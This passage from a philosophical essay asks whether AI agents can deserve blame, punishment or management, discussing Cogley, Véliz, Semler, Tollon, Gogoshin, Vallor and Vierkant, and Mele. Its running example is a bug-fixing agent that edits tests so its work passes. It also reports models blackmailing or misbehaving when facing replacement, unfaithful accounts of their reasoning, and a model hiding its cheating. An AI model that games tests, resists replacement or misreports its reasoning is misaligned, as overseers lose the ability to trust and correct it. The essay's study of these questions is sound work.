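Cogley thinks a punishable robot need not feel pain. Engineers could omit the mechanisms that make animals feel pain from heat, pressure or chemicals. In humans, too, the sensation of pain can occur without its unpleasantness, so he supposes that a robot could have something that does what guilt does for us without being unpleasant, whether or not anyone calls it guilt. He also supposes that the robot's autonomy would cover only its own work, much as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, cannot play chess. In his view, a robot without pain or broad aims would not be a moral patient, and an army could risk it in place of a soldier. This answers Sparrow's worry that any punishable machine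 would be too much like a person to send to war. Language models have made the second supposition look dated, since a single model can discuss chess, military law and divorce.

Cogley argues that such a robot would deserve blame for its wrongs. When we blame someone, we judge that they acted wrongly and ask them to acknowledge it, and the robot can do both the wrong and the acknowledging. He admits that a response that causes no harm is not, strictly speaking, punishment, so he writes "punishment*" for doing to a robot what we do to human offenders, such as disabling or destroying it, in a way that condemns what it did. If people are right to punish one another to deter, educate, condemn or restore trust, he thinks the same reasons apply to punishment*.

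Cogley also argues that it should not trouble us if sanctioning a robot does not harm it. We may harm human offenders because the pain of guilt helps them improve, in which case a robot that improves without pain is preferable. Or we may just enjoy hurting people who have hurt others, and a practice is no worse for failing to satisfy that desire. But many retributivists fit neither description. A judge can believe that a murderer deserves to suffer without enjoying the sentencing or expecting it to improve the murderer. Cogley mentions serious doubts about retributivism but does not address the view in this argument. The argument should persuade people who already justify punishment by its effects, but the judge can reasonably reject it.

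The case against Sparrow still holds even if, as he remarks, a well-designed robot might correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong, with no need for punishment*. Sparrow requires only that punishment would be fitting, and a court can discharge an offender who has already reformed without declaring him innocent.

The more serious problem is with what the robot is supposed to deserve. A human offender's guilt explains why we may do things to him that would wrong an innocent person. Scrapping Cogley's robot needs no such explanation, since an army could scrap a blameless one merely because a newer model had arrived. If investigators then found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, the army would have wasted some money and published a false finding, but it would owe the scrapped robot nothing, so the sanction fails Sparrow's test. Saying that the robot deserves punishment*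 therefore adds very little to saying that it deserves blame.

### Whether blame needs feeling too

Himma thinks that blame is also out of place for anything that feels nothing. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, he requires a moral agent to know right from wrong. To do so, it must have moral concepts, grasp basic principles, see which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it to clear cases, such as recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone. Himma admits that none of these requirements mentions consciousness, but he thinks they all presuppose it. A language model can now meet most of them, at least in words, so his case against blaming one depends almost entirely on that presupposition.

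Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an agent must have felt something good or bad to understand why it matters how others feel. She uses the example of a zombie, which in philosophy is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as we do but has no experiences. If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. The agent need not have had the same experience as the other person, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. In her view, a machine that has felt nothing may keep a ranked list of "values" without valuing anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Véliz adds that we need no permission to modify or terminate an algorithm, and calls punishing robots "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only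 for a being that values it.

Some of her supporting examples are out of date. She wrote that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons, and that an algorithm cannot refuse its line of work. People now change what a language model does by giving it reasons, and models refuse some tasks as harmful. This doesn't refute her, because she argues that no behaviour, however human, could be enough. But her case now has to rest on what feeling contributes to moral understanding.

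In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require feeling, because an agent without experience could have each of the abilities that moral agency seems to require, such as acting intentionally, having moral concepts and responding to moral reasons. Understanding is the hardest ability to explain this way, but Semler points out that understanding how others suffer always takes us beyond our own experience. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression, and no human knows what pain is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it is wrong to hurt one. A zombie, which has no experience, might injure somebody, explain why that was wrong and offer to compensate the victim. Semler sees no good reason to excuse it merely because it doesn't know how an injury feels.

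Everyone in Semler's examples has felt something, however, and Véliz requires only that. Semler acknowledges the problem, grants that the argument is partly speculative, and challenges opponents to say what a minimum of feeling would add. One possible answer is that feeling shows an agent what makes pain bad. A being that had never felt anything could learn that people avoid pain, complain of it and call it bad, and still only be repeating their judgment when it called pain bad itself. It is hard to tell whether that matters for responsibility, because we have never met a being that had all the other abilities but could not feel.

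Semler is more cautious about practices built around feeling, saying that praise meant to make someone happy would be out of place with a zombie and that retributive views concern something other than moral agency. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) adds that an agent without consciousness would not be a moral patient, which affects its relationships and some forms of responsibility. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do rather than how they feel, can therefore say that a machine is blameworthy but not punishable. This rejects Sparrow's first step, the inference from being responsible to being punishable. Kneer and Christen give some support to separating blame from punishment by noting that retributivism is mainly a theory of punishment and that its claims do not apply straightforwardly to blame.

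Watson's test for accountability was whether others can fairly sanction the agent. If a machine has nothing to lose, no sanction can be unfair to it. This gives a defender of machine sanctions only limited support, because no sanction can be unfair to a bridge either, and a bridge is not accountable.

### A dilemma for machine sanctions

If a machine cannot suffer, retraining or deleting it is not punishment. If it can suffer, people need the same sort of justification for doing these things as for harming anyone else.

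A defender of sanctions for machines can accept that a sanction that causes no suffering may not be punishment. A medical board that withdraws a surgeon's licence to protect patients imposes a sanction without aiming to make the surgeon suffer. But the defender can then no longer claim that the machine deserves the sanction, and has to justify it by its effects and by whatever it expresses.

If penalties hurt the machine, developers would have to establish that it was guilty before penalising it, and keep the penalty in proportion to the offence. They could no longer double a penalty in training just because their reviewers were missing too many offences. Most training also penalises plain mistakes, so the treatment of offenders would be a small part of the problem. Deletion would resemble execution, and retraining would resemble altering a convict's character without his consent, which many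 people would refuse to allow even if it were kinder than prison. Developers could not defend themselves by saying that the machine was manufactured. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on how much moral consideration a being deserves.

Suffering may not be quite the right test, however. A machine that could suffer might feel nothing while suspended, like a patient under general anaesthetic, though it might dread the suspension beforehand. Machines might also have moral claims on us without being able to suffer. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* notes that a broadly Kantian view would base such claims on rational capacities rather than suffering.

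It seems better to ask whether the machine has anything to lose. If a sanction deprives the machine of enough to count as punishment, the machine also has a claim not to be deprived undeservedly. The loss and the claim can both be slight. A machine with weak interests might be open to mild punishment, which would need only a modest justification, as when a parent sends a small child to her room. This is probably the most coherent version of attenuated punishment, but it requires evidence that the machine has interests, and good behaviour after retraining is not such evidence.

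Nobody yet knows with confidence which side of the dilemma applies to language models, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has made commitments with that uncertainty in mind. In November 2025 it undertook to keep the parameters of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Another was safety, since some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

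The commitment rules out deleting a released model without a backup, the measure that Floridi and Sanders compared to capital punishment. Anthropic may still withdraw a model or train a changed version. The commitment limits how the company may sanction a model, but it protects models whether they have behaved well or badly, so it implies no judgment about guilt.

The company that owns the bug-fixing agent could take similar care if it did not know whether the agent had anything to lose. It could restrict or suspend the agent before trying anything permanent, and save a copy before retraining it. A careful engineer would probably do the same with a program she was certain felt nothing, in case retraining made it worse.

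## Whether managing a machine is a way of holding it responsible

In Strawson's account, managing, treating and training people is what we do once we have stopped holding them responsible. This makes it hard for the company to defend even the modest claim that it holds its bug-fixing agent responsible without punishing it. The company may base that claim on the fact that it acts when the agent breaks a rule and wants the agent to do better next time. But if Strawson is right, the sanctions it lists would be ways of exempting the agent from responsibility.

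Two people can lose the same freedom for these two reasons. A judge sends a man to prison for starting a fire, and a health officer confines another man who has a dangerous infection. Strawson thinks we withdraw some of our goodwill from the prisoner because we still see him as a member of the moral community who has flouted its demands. The patient hasn't violated any such demands, and he could reasonably object if the officer called his confinement a sanction. According to the critic, everything on the company's list, from read-only files to deletion, is a precaution like the health officer's.

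This objection doesn't show that the agent is beyond blame, since we also manage people we could blame, like the probation officer's client. The critic must also argue that management is the only appropriate response to a machine.

### Exempt in all three senses

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, offers such an argument for each of Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility. The first argument concerns anger. In the paper's example, a man's phone shows an error while he is ordering running shoes, and he misses a special offer. His anger makes some sense, because the phone has frustrated his plan. But someone who is angry at an agent is also making a complaint and may want revenge, and it would be absurd to take revenge on a phone.

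Tollon argues that AI systems are exempt from accountability because they cannot weigh others' interests or take the point of view of someone they have harmed. They are exempt from attributability because they care about nothing, and any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. They are exempt from answerability because they make no judgements. Engineers may be able to explain an output by tracing what produced it, but justifying the output requires appealing to standards outside the system, which Tollon thinks only people can do.

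Parts of Tollon's argument now look weaker. Anthropic did not want Claude to blackmail anyone, so that tendency was hardly a value the company had given it. Language models also reverse the contrast between explaining and justifying, since a model will offer a justification for almost anything while engineers still struggle to trace how it reached its answer. Tollon could reply that a model's words are a justification only if a judgement lies behind them. The argument about accountability remains more convincing, because a model could produce words of sympathy without having a point of view from which to sympathise. That argument is provisional, since Tollon claims only that no existing system is conscious and leaves open whether one could be.

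A Strawsonian can accept that some possible machines would be responsible. One version of the view distinguishes weak AI, which imitates human behaviour but has no inner life, from strong AI, which behaves as we do and has one. Its standard for exemption comes from Pamela Hieronymi, who reads Strawson as exempting those who lack the abilities that are ordinary in the actual moral community. Ordinary members can feel resentment and guilt, recognise other people's resentment as a demand for better treatment, and respond to that demand. A strong AI with these abilities could be responsible if people were inclined to react to it as they do to each other. A weak AI would be exempt no matter how well it imitated us or how many such systems there were, just as children would not become fully responsible by outnumbering adults.

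The two kinds are hard to tell apart because nobody can directly observe a feeling in a machine or in another person. One suggestion is to follow scientists who study octopuses, and credit a machine with a human-like ability only when nothing else explains its behaviour. The rule is sensible for octopuses because they can't imitate what people have written. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about guilt and resentment, so imitation will nearly always be another possible explanation. If applied strictly to behaviour, the rule might exclude a strong AI for ever.

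### What separates a responsible machine from a thermostat

Anyone who counts management as a way of holding something responsible has to explain why adjusting a thermostat or training a dog doesn't count. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, take a more extreme example from the philosopher Per-Erik Milam, who points out that an asteroid does not become a responsible agent just because we can steer it away from the Earth. Milam requires that the influence work on the target's moral agency. This is surely right, but it doesn't help us recognise whether a machine has moral agency.

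Requiring the machine to learn is not enough, because dogs learn too. A better test is whether our reason for objecting affects what it learns. A dog learns from the tone and timing of a scolding, and would learn just as much if the words were different. But the eight-year-old who hit her brother learns something different if her parents say that it hurt him than if they say that the neighbours might have seen.

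| Target | How people change it | Does it matter why they object? | Can it dispute the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Push it off course | No | No |
| Thermostat | Turn the dial | No | No |
| Dog | Scold and reward it | No, only tone and timing | No |
| Bug-fixing agent, in retraining | Give edited tests a low score | No | No |
| Bug-fixing agent, in conversation | Tell it what it did wrong | Yes, at least partly | Yes, in words |
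| Eight-year-old | Explain, and insist on an apology | Yes | Yes |

The agent has two rows because the measure with a lasting effect is different from the one that resembles a reproach. Retraining by score works on the agent roughly as scolding works on a dog. Telling it what it did wrong is closer to how we treat the child, but the effect usually ends with the conversation. Training on reasons, which worked so well for Kutasov and colleagues, lies somewhere between the two. The content of the reasons may well have mattered, but the model could not dispute them.

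A machine would differ from a dog in the way that matters for responsibility if it understood the reason for a complaint, applied that reason to cases the complaint did not cover, objected when the complaint was mistaken, and continued to act on the outcome afterwards. Current models sometimes do some of these things. A machine can be managed successfully without doing any of them, so successful management is poor evidence that the machine is responsible.

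### Blame as a message

Many philosophers would expect the reason for a complaint to matter, because they think of blame as a form of communication. Watson describes it as a demand for reasonable regard, and a demand calls for a reply. The blamer hopes for a reply called uptake, in which the target understands and accepts the blame. As Gogoshin (2021) reports in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Coleen Macnamara thinks uptake consists of feeling guilt and expressing it by making amends. Miranda Fricker similarly thinks that blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel remorse and, through it, see the wrong as the victim does.

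A robot that feels no guilt cannot reply in this way. Dina Babushkina concludes in *Robots to Blame?* (2020) that blaming robots does not meet the conditions for rational blame and resentment, and that it is also morally wrong in itself. Gogoshin, discussing the same objection, adds that nobody could forgive a robot either. She calls the result a "blame vacuum" and takes seriously the worry that people would use robots as scapegoats.

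The charge of irrationality is the more persuasive of the two. Shouting at a printer is pointless, but it seems to wrong somebody only if it diverts blame from a person who deserves it. Cogley's machine guilt might answer even the charge of irrationality, but Fricker and Macnamara would accept that answer only if they stopped requiring the wrongdoer to feel guilt or remorse.

Blame may also be addressed to people other than its target. Angela Smith and Talbert treat blame as a protest against what the wrongdoer's act implied about the victim, and Smith allows that the protester may be seeking acknowledgement from the moral community instead of from the wrongdoer. The families of the soldiers in Libya could therefore protest even if the drone couldn't take in their protest. This makes public condemnation of a machine easier to understand, but it doesn't make the machine responsible. It is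 still unclear whether a drone's act can imply that the soldiers did not matter, or whether only the decision to launch the drone can imply that.

Vallor and Vierkant trace the problem to what they call the vulnerability gap, which concerns more than guilt. They compare two diagnostic errors that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, the patient was at his doctor's mercy, but the doctor now stands to lose her reputation, her confidence and perhaps her livelihood. Each can recognise what the other has at stake. The patient also has duties to her, such as listening to her answer before deciding what should follow. In the second, the patient uploads his test results to an autonomous system, which has no reputation or livelihood to lose. A professional checks samples of the system's work but never meets the patient.

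Vallor and Vierkant think this matters more than the lack of knowledge and control that Matthias emphasised, because people often lack those too. They cite experiments in which subliminal images of a national flag affected how participants voted. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how reliable such findings are, but their general point depends only on the weaker claim that people often don't know exactly why they acted, which is hard to deny.

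But someone can be responsible without being vulnerable to their victim's blame. Talbert's hardened Mafiosi don't care what their victims think of them, yet we hold them responsible. Vallor and Vierkant could answer that even a Mafioso cares about somebody's opinion, perhaps that of his own men, whereas a machine doesn't care about anyone's. That seems true of a diagnostic system. For more sophisticated machines, their argument depends on the claim that the machine parts of any such system feel nothing, which they say "goes without saying". Someone who is unsure whether language models feel anything should be about equally unsure whether this gap is permanent.

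### Asking a machine why

Of the senses of responsibility, language models seem to do best at answerability, because anyone can ask a model why it did something and get a fluent reply. Tigard has proposed a modest version for machines, technological answerability, in which a system recognises that people want an answer and gives one. In Tollon's example, a Netflix user asks why the service recommended a programme and learns that it was because of his viewing history or a sponsorship deal. Tollon also warns that companies may design answers that satisfy people while hiding what is wrong with the system.

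A model's account of its reasoning may be misleading even if nobody designed it to be. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as taught in school.

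Those models are now old, but Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem in 2026 in the model that called its own cheating a way to prevent cheating. If the company asks its bug-fixing agent why it edited a test, the agent may give a good reason for editing tests, even though that reason had little to do with what it did.

Vallor and Vierkant point to evidence that people, too, often confabulate their explanations, sincerely making them up after the event. An inaccurate explanation therefore can't by itself show that a machine is not answerable. The commitments a speaker takes on by giving an explanation seem to matter more. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience may be wrong about her motive, but her colleagues will now expect her to reject the next inexperienced applicant, and she will probably feel some pressure to be consistent. A model's explanation usually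 doesn't constrain what it does in its next conversation. *Asymmetric Communication* argued that even within a conversation the model does not itself keep track of its commitments.

Answering for something can also involve more than explaining it. Vallor and Vierkant follow the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who counts apologies, remedies and reform among the answers people may owe. If a woman hits you without thinking, you have a right to ask her why, even if she has no reason to give. If she borrows your car and a passing driver dents it, she is not to blame, but she should tell you what she saw and help you report it to the police.

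The bug-fixing agent could give some of these further answers. It could list the tests it had edited, restore them and repair the bugs it had skipped, which would be useful even if it explained its motives poorly. Vallor and Vierkant don't think the agent can recognise that it owes anybody anything, so they would assign the duty to the people who build and run it.

### Whether human blame is any different

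Gogoshin (2021) accepts that robots may lack empathy and guilt, but denies that this excludes them from being responsible agents. Like Strawson, she starts from the practice of holding people responsible. If a responsible agent is a fitting target of that practice, we should look at what the practice detects and encourages, which she thinks is mostly good behaviour, whatever the motive.

We cannot observe motives directly, and we seldom ask about them when people behave well. We thank a man for helping a stranger even if his only reason is that others are watching, and not blaming people who merely conform encourages them to keep conforming. We ask wrongdoers for their reasons, but usually after we have started to blame them, and their answers are unreliable.

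Gogoshin's main example is a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a bar to see the end of a match. When the friend finds out and resents it, the resentment stings and gives the man a reason to keep his next promise. But the resentment isn't what made breaking this one wrong, since it would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. The man presumably knew the moral reason already. Blame adds an unpleasant consequence, which he learns to associate with breaking promises, and the resulting habit may last after the threat of blame has gone. She calls this "programming one another".

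Gogoshin infers that responsibility requires only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms. Acting for the moral reason itself, which she calls moral autonomy, is a higher achievement that our practices can neither verify nor guarantee. A robot that reliably kept the norms of its role would therefore meet the standard we apply to one another and count as a member of the moral community. It would not need to be sensitive to disapproval, because humans need that sensitivity only to learn to comply. Nor does it matter that engineers determined how it behaves. Susan Wolf argued that someone incapable of cruelty can still deserve praise for being kind. Gogoshin adds that critics who set the standard higher will probably have to exclude many of the people we now hold responsible.

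If she is right, managing behaviour is most of what we do to each other, so managing someone would not be a sign that we had exempted him, and the objection from Strawson would lose most of its force.

But we do consider motive when we blame or thank people, though we often have little evidence of it. "He didn't mean to" can end our resentment even though the behaviour is unchanged, and we may take back our thanks when we discover that a helper was showing off. Like Coeckelbergh's juries, we use behaviour as evidence of something else, often the regard, or lack of it, behind what someone did.

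Gogoshin's standard also misclassifies some agents. She says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that responsibility requires, even though we treat them as responsible. A burglar who reoffends after every sentence would then be less responsible for his tenth burglary than an honest person would be for her first. She also suggests that some self-driving cars may already have the relevant competence. A car that stops for every pedestrian does follow the rules better than many drivers, but by that measure a lift that never closes its doors on anyone would also be competent in its narrower role. She could exclude the lift by requiring machines to apply norms in unfamiliar situations, but this would not obviously exclude the car.

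Her account of how blame changes people is more convincing than her account of what makes them responsible. Much everyday blame probably works as she describes, which weakens any criticism that compares the crudest machine training with the most thoughtful human blame.

### What Gogoshin concedes

Gogoshin admits that robots could not do everything we expect of people we hold accountable. She doubts that we would see any point in blaming or punishing a robot that killed many people, and she expects that we would pursue the humans behind it where we could. She replies that an agent can be responsible even if nobody has reason to blame it actively, a distinction she takes from Smith. For example, a man can be responsible for a rude remark that his friends decide to overlook. Her reply is harder to accept for a kind of agent that might never be appropriate to blame, because she herself determines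 who is responsible by looking at our practices.

She also concedes that a robot's performance of sorrow might not satisfy anyone, but replies that we already fail to get satisfaction from many human wrongdoers, including people struggling with addiction or poverty. For them she proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would help the wronged and stand in for wrongdoers who cannot make amends. She thinks similar institutions could cover robots. Engineers could also make reform possible by designing robots so that our negative reactions made them less likely to repeat an act. A company that accepted her conclusion would then have little reason to treat its machine differently than a critic would who regarded it as a faulty product. Belonging to her moral community does not give a robot rights either, because rights may depend on sentience or personhood.

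In her 2024 article, Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible, either in the sense of deserving blame or of being fitting targets of it. She argues that this is less of a loss than people think because blame often works badly. It can make people care more about avoiding censure than avoiding harm, and those who lack the means to make amends may be blamed further for not making them.

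Gogoshin draws on Bruce Waller's account of Toyota. Waller says that the carmaker at first fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so they hid defects until small problems had become large ones. Later it treated a reported mistake as useful information about the whole process, and quality improved greatly. Gogoshin would take the same approach to machines. Before anyone deploys an AI system, the people it would significantly affect should know what it does and how often it fails, and should agree that its role is worth the risk. They can then treat its errors as something to learn from.

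The parallel with machines is closer than Gogoshin makes it, since penalising visible misconduct can teach a model to hide it, much as Toyota's workers hid defects. One company's history does not show that blame is usually harmful, and air traffic control, Waller's other example, is also a workplace with unusually good records of what went wrong. Still, the article gives little support to anyone who hopes to extend our practice of blame to machines. Gogoshin argued in 2021 that machines could meet the standard of that practice, but three years later she doubted that the practice was worth extending.

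She does mention one approach that might suit a defender better, Hanna Pickard's argument that people with addictions do better when others hold them responsible without blaming them. If a clinician can ask a patient to answer for his drinking without resenting him, a lack of resentment does not show that someone has been exempted from responsibility. But the clinician is talking to a person who can understand what she is asking and why.

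### Building a responsible agent

McGeer and Manuel Vargas agree with Gogoshin that we should judge blame partly by its effects, but they think blame can produce more than good behaviour. In *Scaffolding agency* (2018), McGeer argues that the reactive attitudes are essential to developing responsible agency. Vargas says our practices of holding people responsible aim to build better beings, who become more responsive to moral considerations over time. Vallor and Vierkant, who broadly accept this approach, compare responsible agency to competent mountain biking. It is a skill that people must keep practising, unlike a fixed trait such as lactose intolerance, and they need other people's reactions to practise it. Blame is "proleptic" on such accounts because when we blame someone, we treat him as a responsible agent partly to help him become one.

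This answers the over-inclusion problem better than Gogoshin's standard does. In a passage that Gogoshin (2023) quotes in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, McGeer requires a susceptibility to the reactive attitudes "experienced as a form of moral address", so it isn't enough for the target to change. A dog does not experience a scolding as a claim about what it owed someone. Vallor and Vierkant reject Gogoshin's view of machines for a related reason. They say that engineers can give a machine better tendencies, but that it can't maintain a moral skill unless it understands norms and the reasons behind people's reactions.

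Gogoshin doubts that blame reliably builds such understanding even in humans. A driver may keep to the speed limit only to avoid a fine. She argues that blame can do what McGeer hopes only if it comes from someone with the right moral views, in the right amount, and reaches a person disposed to take it well, and that even then it may fail. This is a fair criticism of the claim that blame generally improves people. But it doesn't rule out that blame sometimes does, which is all McGeer needs to explain how people can become responsible partly through being held responsible.

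A machine would not need to understand morality at the start to develop in this way, since small children don't either. Strawson describes parents as moving gradually from the objective attitude to the ordinary one, while "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". He also describes a psychoanalyst who suspends the usual moral reactions to a patient in the hope of making that suspension unnecessary. Both manage somebody, but their management is meant to give way to the ordinary attitude. Perhaps managing a machine could be a way of holding it responsible if it had a similar aim.

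The company could try something similar with its agent. It could explain each complaint, store the explanation in the agent's memory, let the agent argue, and return permissions as the agent needed less checking. If the agent began to correct faults that nobody had complained about, for reasons people had given it in other cases, that would be some evidence of a moral skill. It would be weaker evidence than the same progress in a child, because the agent had learned to talk about such reasons from human writing before anyone corrected it. Vallor and Vierkant would still expect only better tendencies. They may be right, but the experiment would at least show whether the agent can extend a reason to new cases or merely avoids a particular mistake.

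Developers may not want the experiment to succeed completely. Parents expect their children to disagree with them one day and sometimes be right. Gogoshin said in 2021 that moral autonomy was neither a realistic nor a desirable goal for robots, and many people who worry about powerful AI would agree that it is undesirable. If the company retrains its agent whenever the agent disputes a correction, it is preparing the agent for a moral autonomy that it will never allow.

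### Whether the dispute is about more than a word

Critics and defenders might restrict, retrain and delete exactly the same machines. If so, whether to call this "management" or "holding responsible" could seem a matter of taste. For an email filter it probably is, because settling the question wouldn't change what anyone does.

For more capable machines, the two descriptions imply different procedures. A manager who learns that one agent has cheated may retrain every similar agent as a precaution, without asking whether the others have done anything. Someone who holds an agent responsible must first establish that this agent cheated and had no excuse. Strawson also remarks that only the authorities could carry out a policy of treating all offenders as objects of treatment and control. Similarly, only those who control the model can retrain it, while anyone with a grievance can blame it.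 The company's customers cannot retrain the agent that left their bugs in place, and usually nothing they say to it lasts beyond the conversation.

The biggest difference between managing an agent and holding it responsible is whether anyone has to listen to it. Suppose the agent edited a test because the test was faulty, and says so. A manager who only wants the tests left alone can retrain the agent anyway. If the company is holding the agent responsible, it has to consider whether the agent was right, and may have to correct the test or the rule instead. This would be worth doing even if the agent were only a machine, for the same reason that Toyota did well to listen to its workers. But the company would then be consulting the agent as it might consult an error log, and would owe it a hearing only if the agent were more than a useful source of information.

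## Designed motives, copies and versions: whose act is sanctioned

A hearing for the bug-fixing agent would make sense only if the agent edited the tests from motives of its own, and if the same agent would then bear the company's response. We rarely need to check either condition with a person, but both are in doubt with a machine, because engineers supply its motives, and because one model can run as thousands of copies and be replaced by a new version next month.

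### Motives that someone else installed

Most arguments against machine responsibility name an ability that machines lack, such as feeling or self-reflection. Engineers can always reply that they will build it into the next model. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä assume for the sake of argument that a robot is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its values and keeps the ones it thinks reasons support best. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because of how it came to have these abilities.

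They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that an agent's autonomy depends on its history as well as its present state of mind. In his best-known case, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. The two women's minds are alike in every relevant respect, but Mele says that only Ann is autonomous.

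On Mele's account, people don't authentically hold a value if they cannot shed it and did not arrange this themselves, even if they never had different values before. Mele imagines a devil who creates someone with unsheddable values already in place, and Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in that position. Learning doesn't change this, because a robot needs some initial goal, such as a reward function that scores its actions, before it has any motive to learn. Somebody else chose that goal, and it shapes everything the robot learns later. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but gives up those values after years of killing and becomes a peace activist.

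The reward function is a poor example for language models because it is part of the training procedure, and the bug-fixing agent keeps editing tests long after the scoring stops. But the argument works about as well without this example, because other people chose the training that produced the agent's tendencies, and the agent can't retrain itself.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. They are answering philosophers who treat a person and a machine acting together as one "hybrid agent", in which the machine carries some of the responsibility. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, attenuated responsibility is possible only as a substitute practice. But to conclude that robots are not responsible at all, rather than just not fully responsible, they must show that design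 removes all of a robot's autonomy. Their earlier paper required a responsible agent to be autonomous only "at least in some measure", which implies that autonomy comes in degrees, and a robot could presumably have a small degree of it.

### What Mele now claims

Hakli and Mäkelä draw on a book that Mele published in 1995. In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, Mele (2025) makes a weaker claim than they need. He says that responsible agents must *lack* a certain kind of history, but he does not insist that they have any history at all. Roughly, a person is not responsible for an act if he was responsible for long-standing values that would have kept him from even wanting to do it, but manipulators suddenly and radically changed his values without his consent, and the new values produced the act. For example, if manipulators give an exceptionally kind woman the values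 of a ruthless killer overnight, she is not responsible for what those values lead her to do the next morning.

A new robot had no earlier values to lose, so this condition doesn't exclude it. Mele is undecided about the imaginary cases that most resemble a new robot. In one, scientists grow unconscious human bodies for years, then give each a copy of some normal adult's whole psychology, including pseudo-memories. These "minutelings" live for at most a minute, and Mele does not lean either way on whether one would be responsible for a decision it made in that time.

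Mele also suggests that an agent lacks *full-blown* responsibility for an act if it has no responsibility for any part of the inner condition that led to the act, a principle that would suit a defender of attenuated responsibility. Children must begin this way, since no child is responsible for the values it starts with, and their first responsible acts are likely to be small, such as helping a playmate find his shoes. By the same principle, a new machine might be slightly responsible for a minor act. But a machine's first act can be a fraud or a bombing, and Mele finds it jarring to combine a child's starting point with an adult's crime. He thinks this may be why our intuitions about agents who come into existence fully formed are so unsteady.

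Mele's condition is a problem for retraining as a sanction. Suppose a model were responsible for values it had held for a long time, and its developer changed them suddenly and radically. On Mele's account, the model would not be responsible for acts that its old values had ruled out and its new ones produced. Retraining would have made a responsible agent's later good conduct someone else's work. Removing one bad habit is probably too small a change to have this effect, but changing the model's whole character, which a defender of reform would most like to see, could have it.

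### Upbringing and loose design

Human beings also get their first motives from elsewhere, through their genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, and that being determined by outside causes does not by itself destroy autonomy. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, objects that this reply addresses the wrong challenge, because someone can agree that determined agents may be responsible and still ask how designing a machine differs from bringing up a child.

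Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a human embryo so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later, after thinking it over rationally. Harry Frankfurt would hold Ernie responsible, because he thinks it matters what sort of person someone is, not how he became that way. Fischer would too, although he excuses people who were manipulated as adults, such as Beth, whose own way of making decisions was overridden by brainwashers. Ernie had no earlier way of making decisions for Diana to override. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that an ordinary couple conceive Ernie with an equally specific plan for him, and says that their intentions have no bearing on his responsibility as an adult. If that is right, an engineer's intentions should not excuse a machine either.

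Gudmunsen tries to find a difference that excuses designed machines without excusing everyone. The proposal is that agents do not act autonomously if someone else's action is the "causal source" of their behavior, meaning the cause most strongly and reliably connected to it. Parents choose to have a child, but evolution and chance determine the child's genes, and upbringing determines only part of what the child later does. A designer's choices normally determine most of what a machine does. Gudmunsen concludes that no artificial system existing in 2023 was autonomous, though one that had evolved under loose enough control might be.

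Oddly, this means that if Beth had become Ann's double by passing through a freak electrical field, she would count as autonomous, because no agent changed her. Gudmunsen accepts this, but Mele doesn't, and it is hard to see why Beth's colleagues should judge her late nights differently depending on whether the field or the dean had changed her values.

Language models also fit the test badly. Developers choose the training text and the rewards, but millions of people wrote that text without designing anything, and the results often surprise the developers. For example, someone who trains a model on insecure code in order to study such code can make it hostile on other subjects without choosing to. Gudmunsen's test does not require a designer to intend the outcome, so the developer might still be the causal source of a model's fraud. But this would depend on how reliably the developer's choices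 lead to fraud, which would have to be tested by experiment.

Another argument compares design with covert manipulation, in which someone controls what a person wants, so that he does what the manipulator wants while feeling free. A man who can only rob his neighbour or slander him may still be responsible for what he does, because he may do it gladly. He is excused, however, if someone else planted his wish to harm the neighbour, and on this argument designers plant a machine's aims in the same way. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not free it, since it would judge each revision by the aims it already had. The argument allows for an exception if the design is general enough, for example if engineers tell a robot only to make people happy and leave it to find out how.

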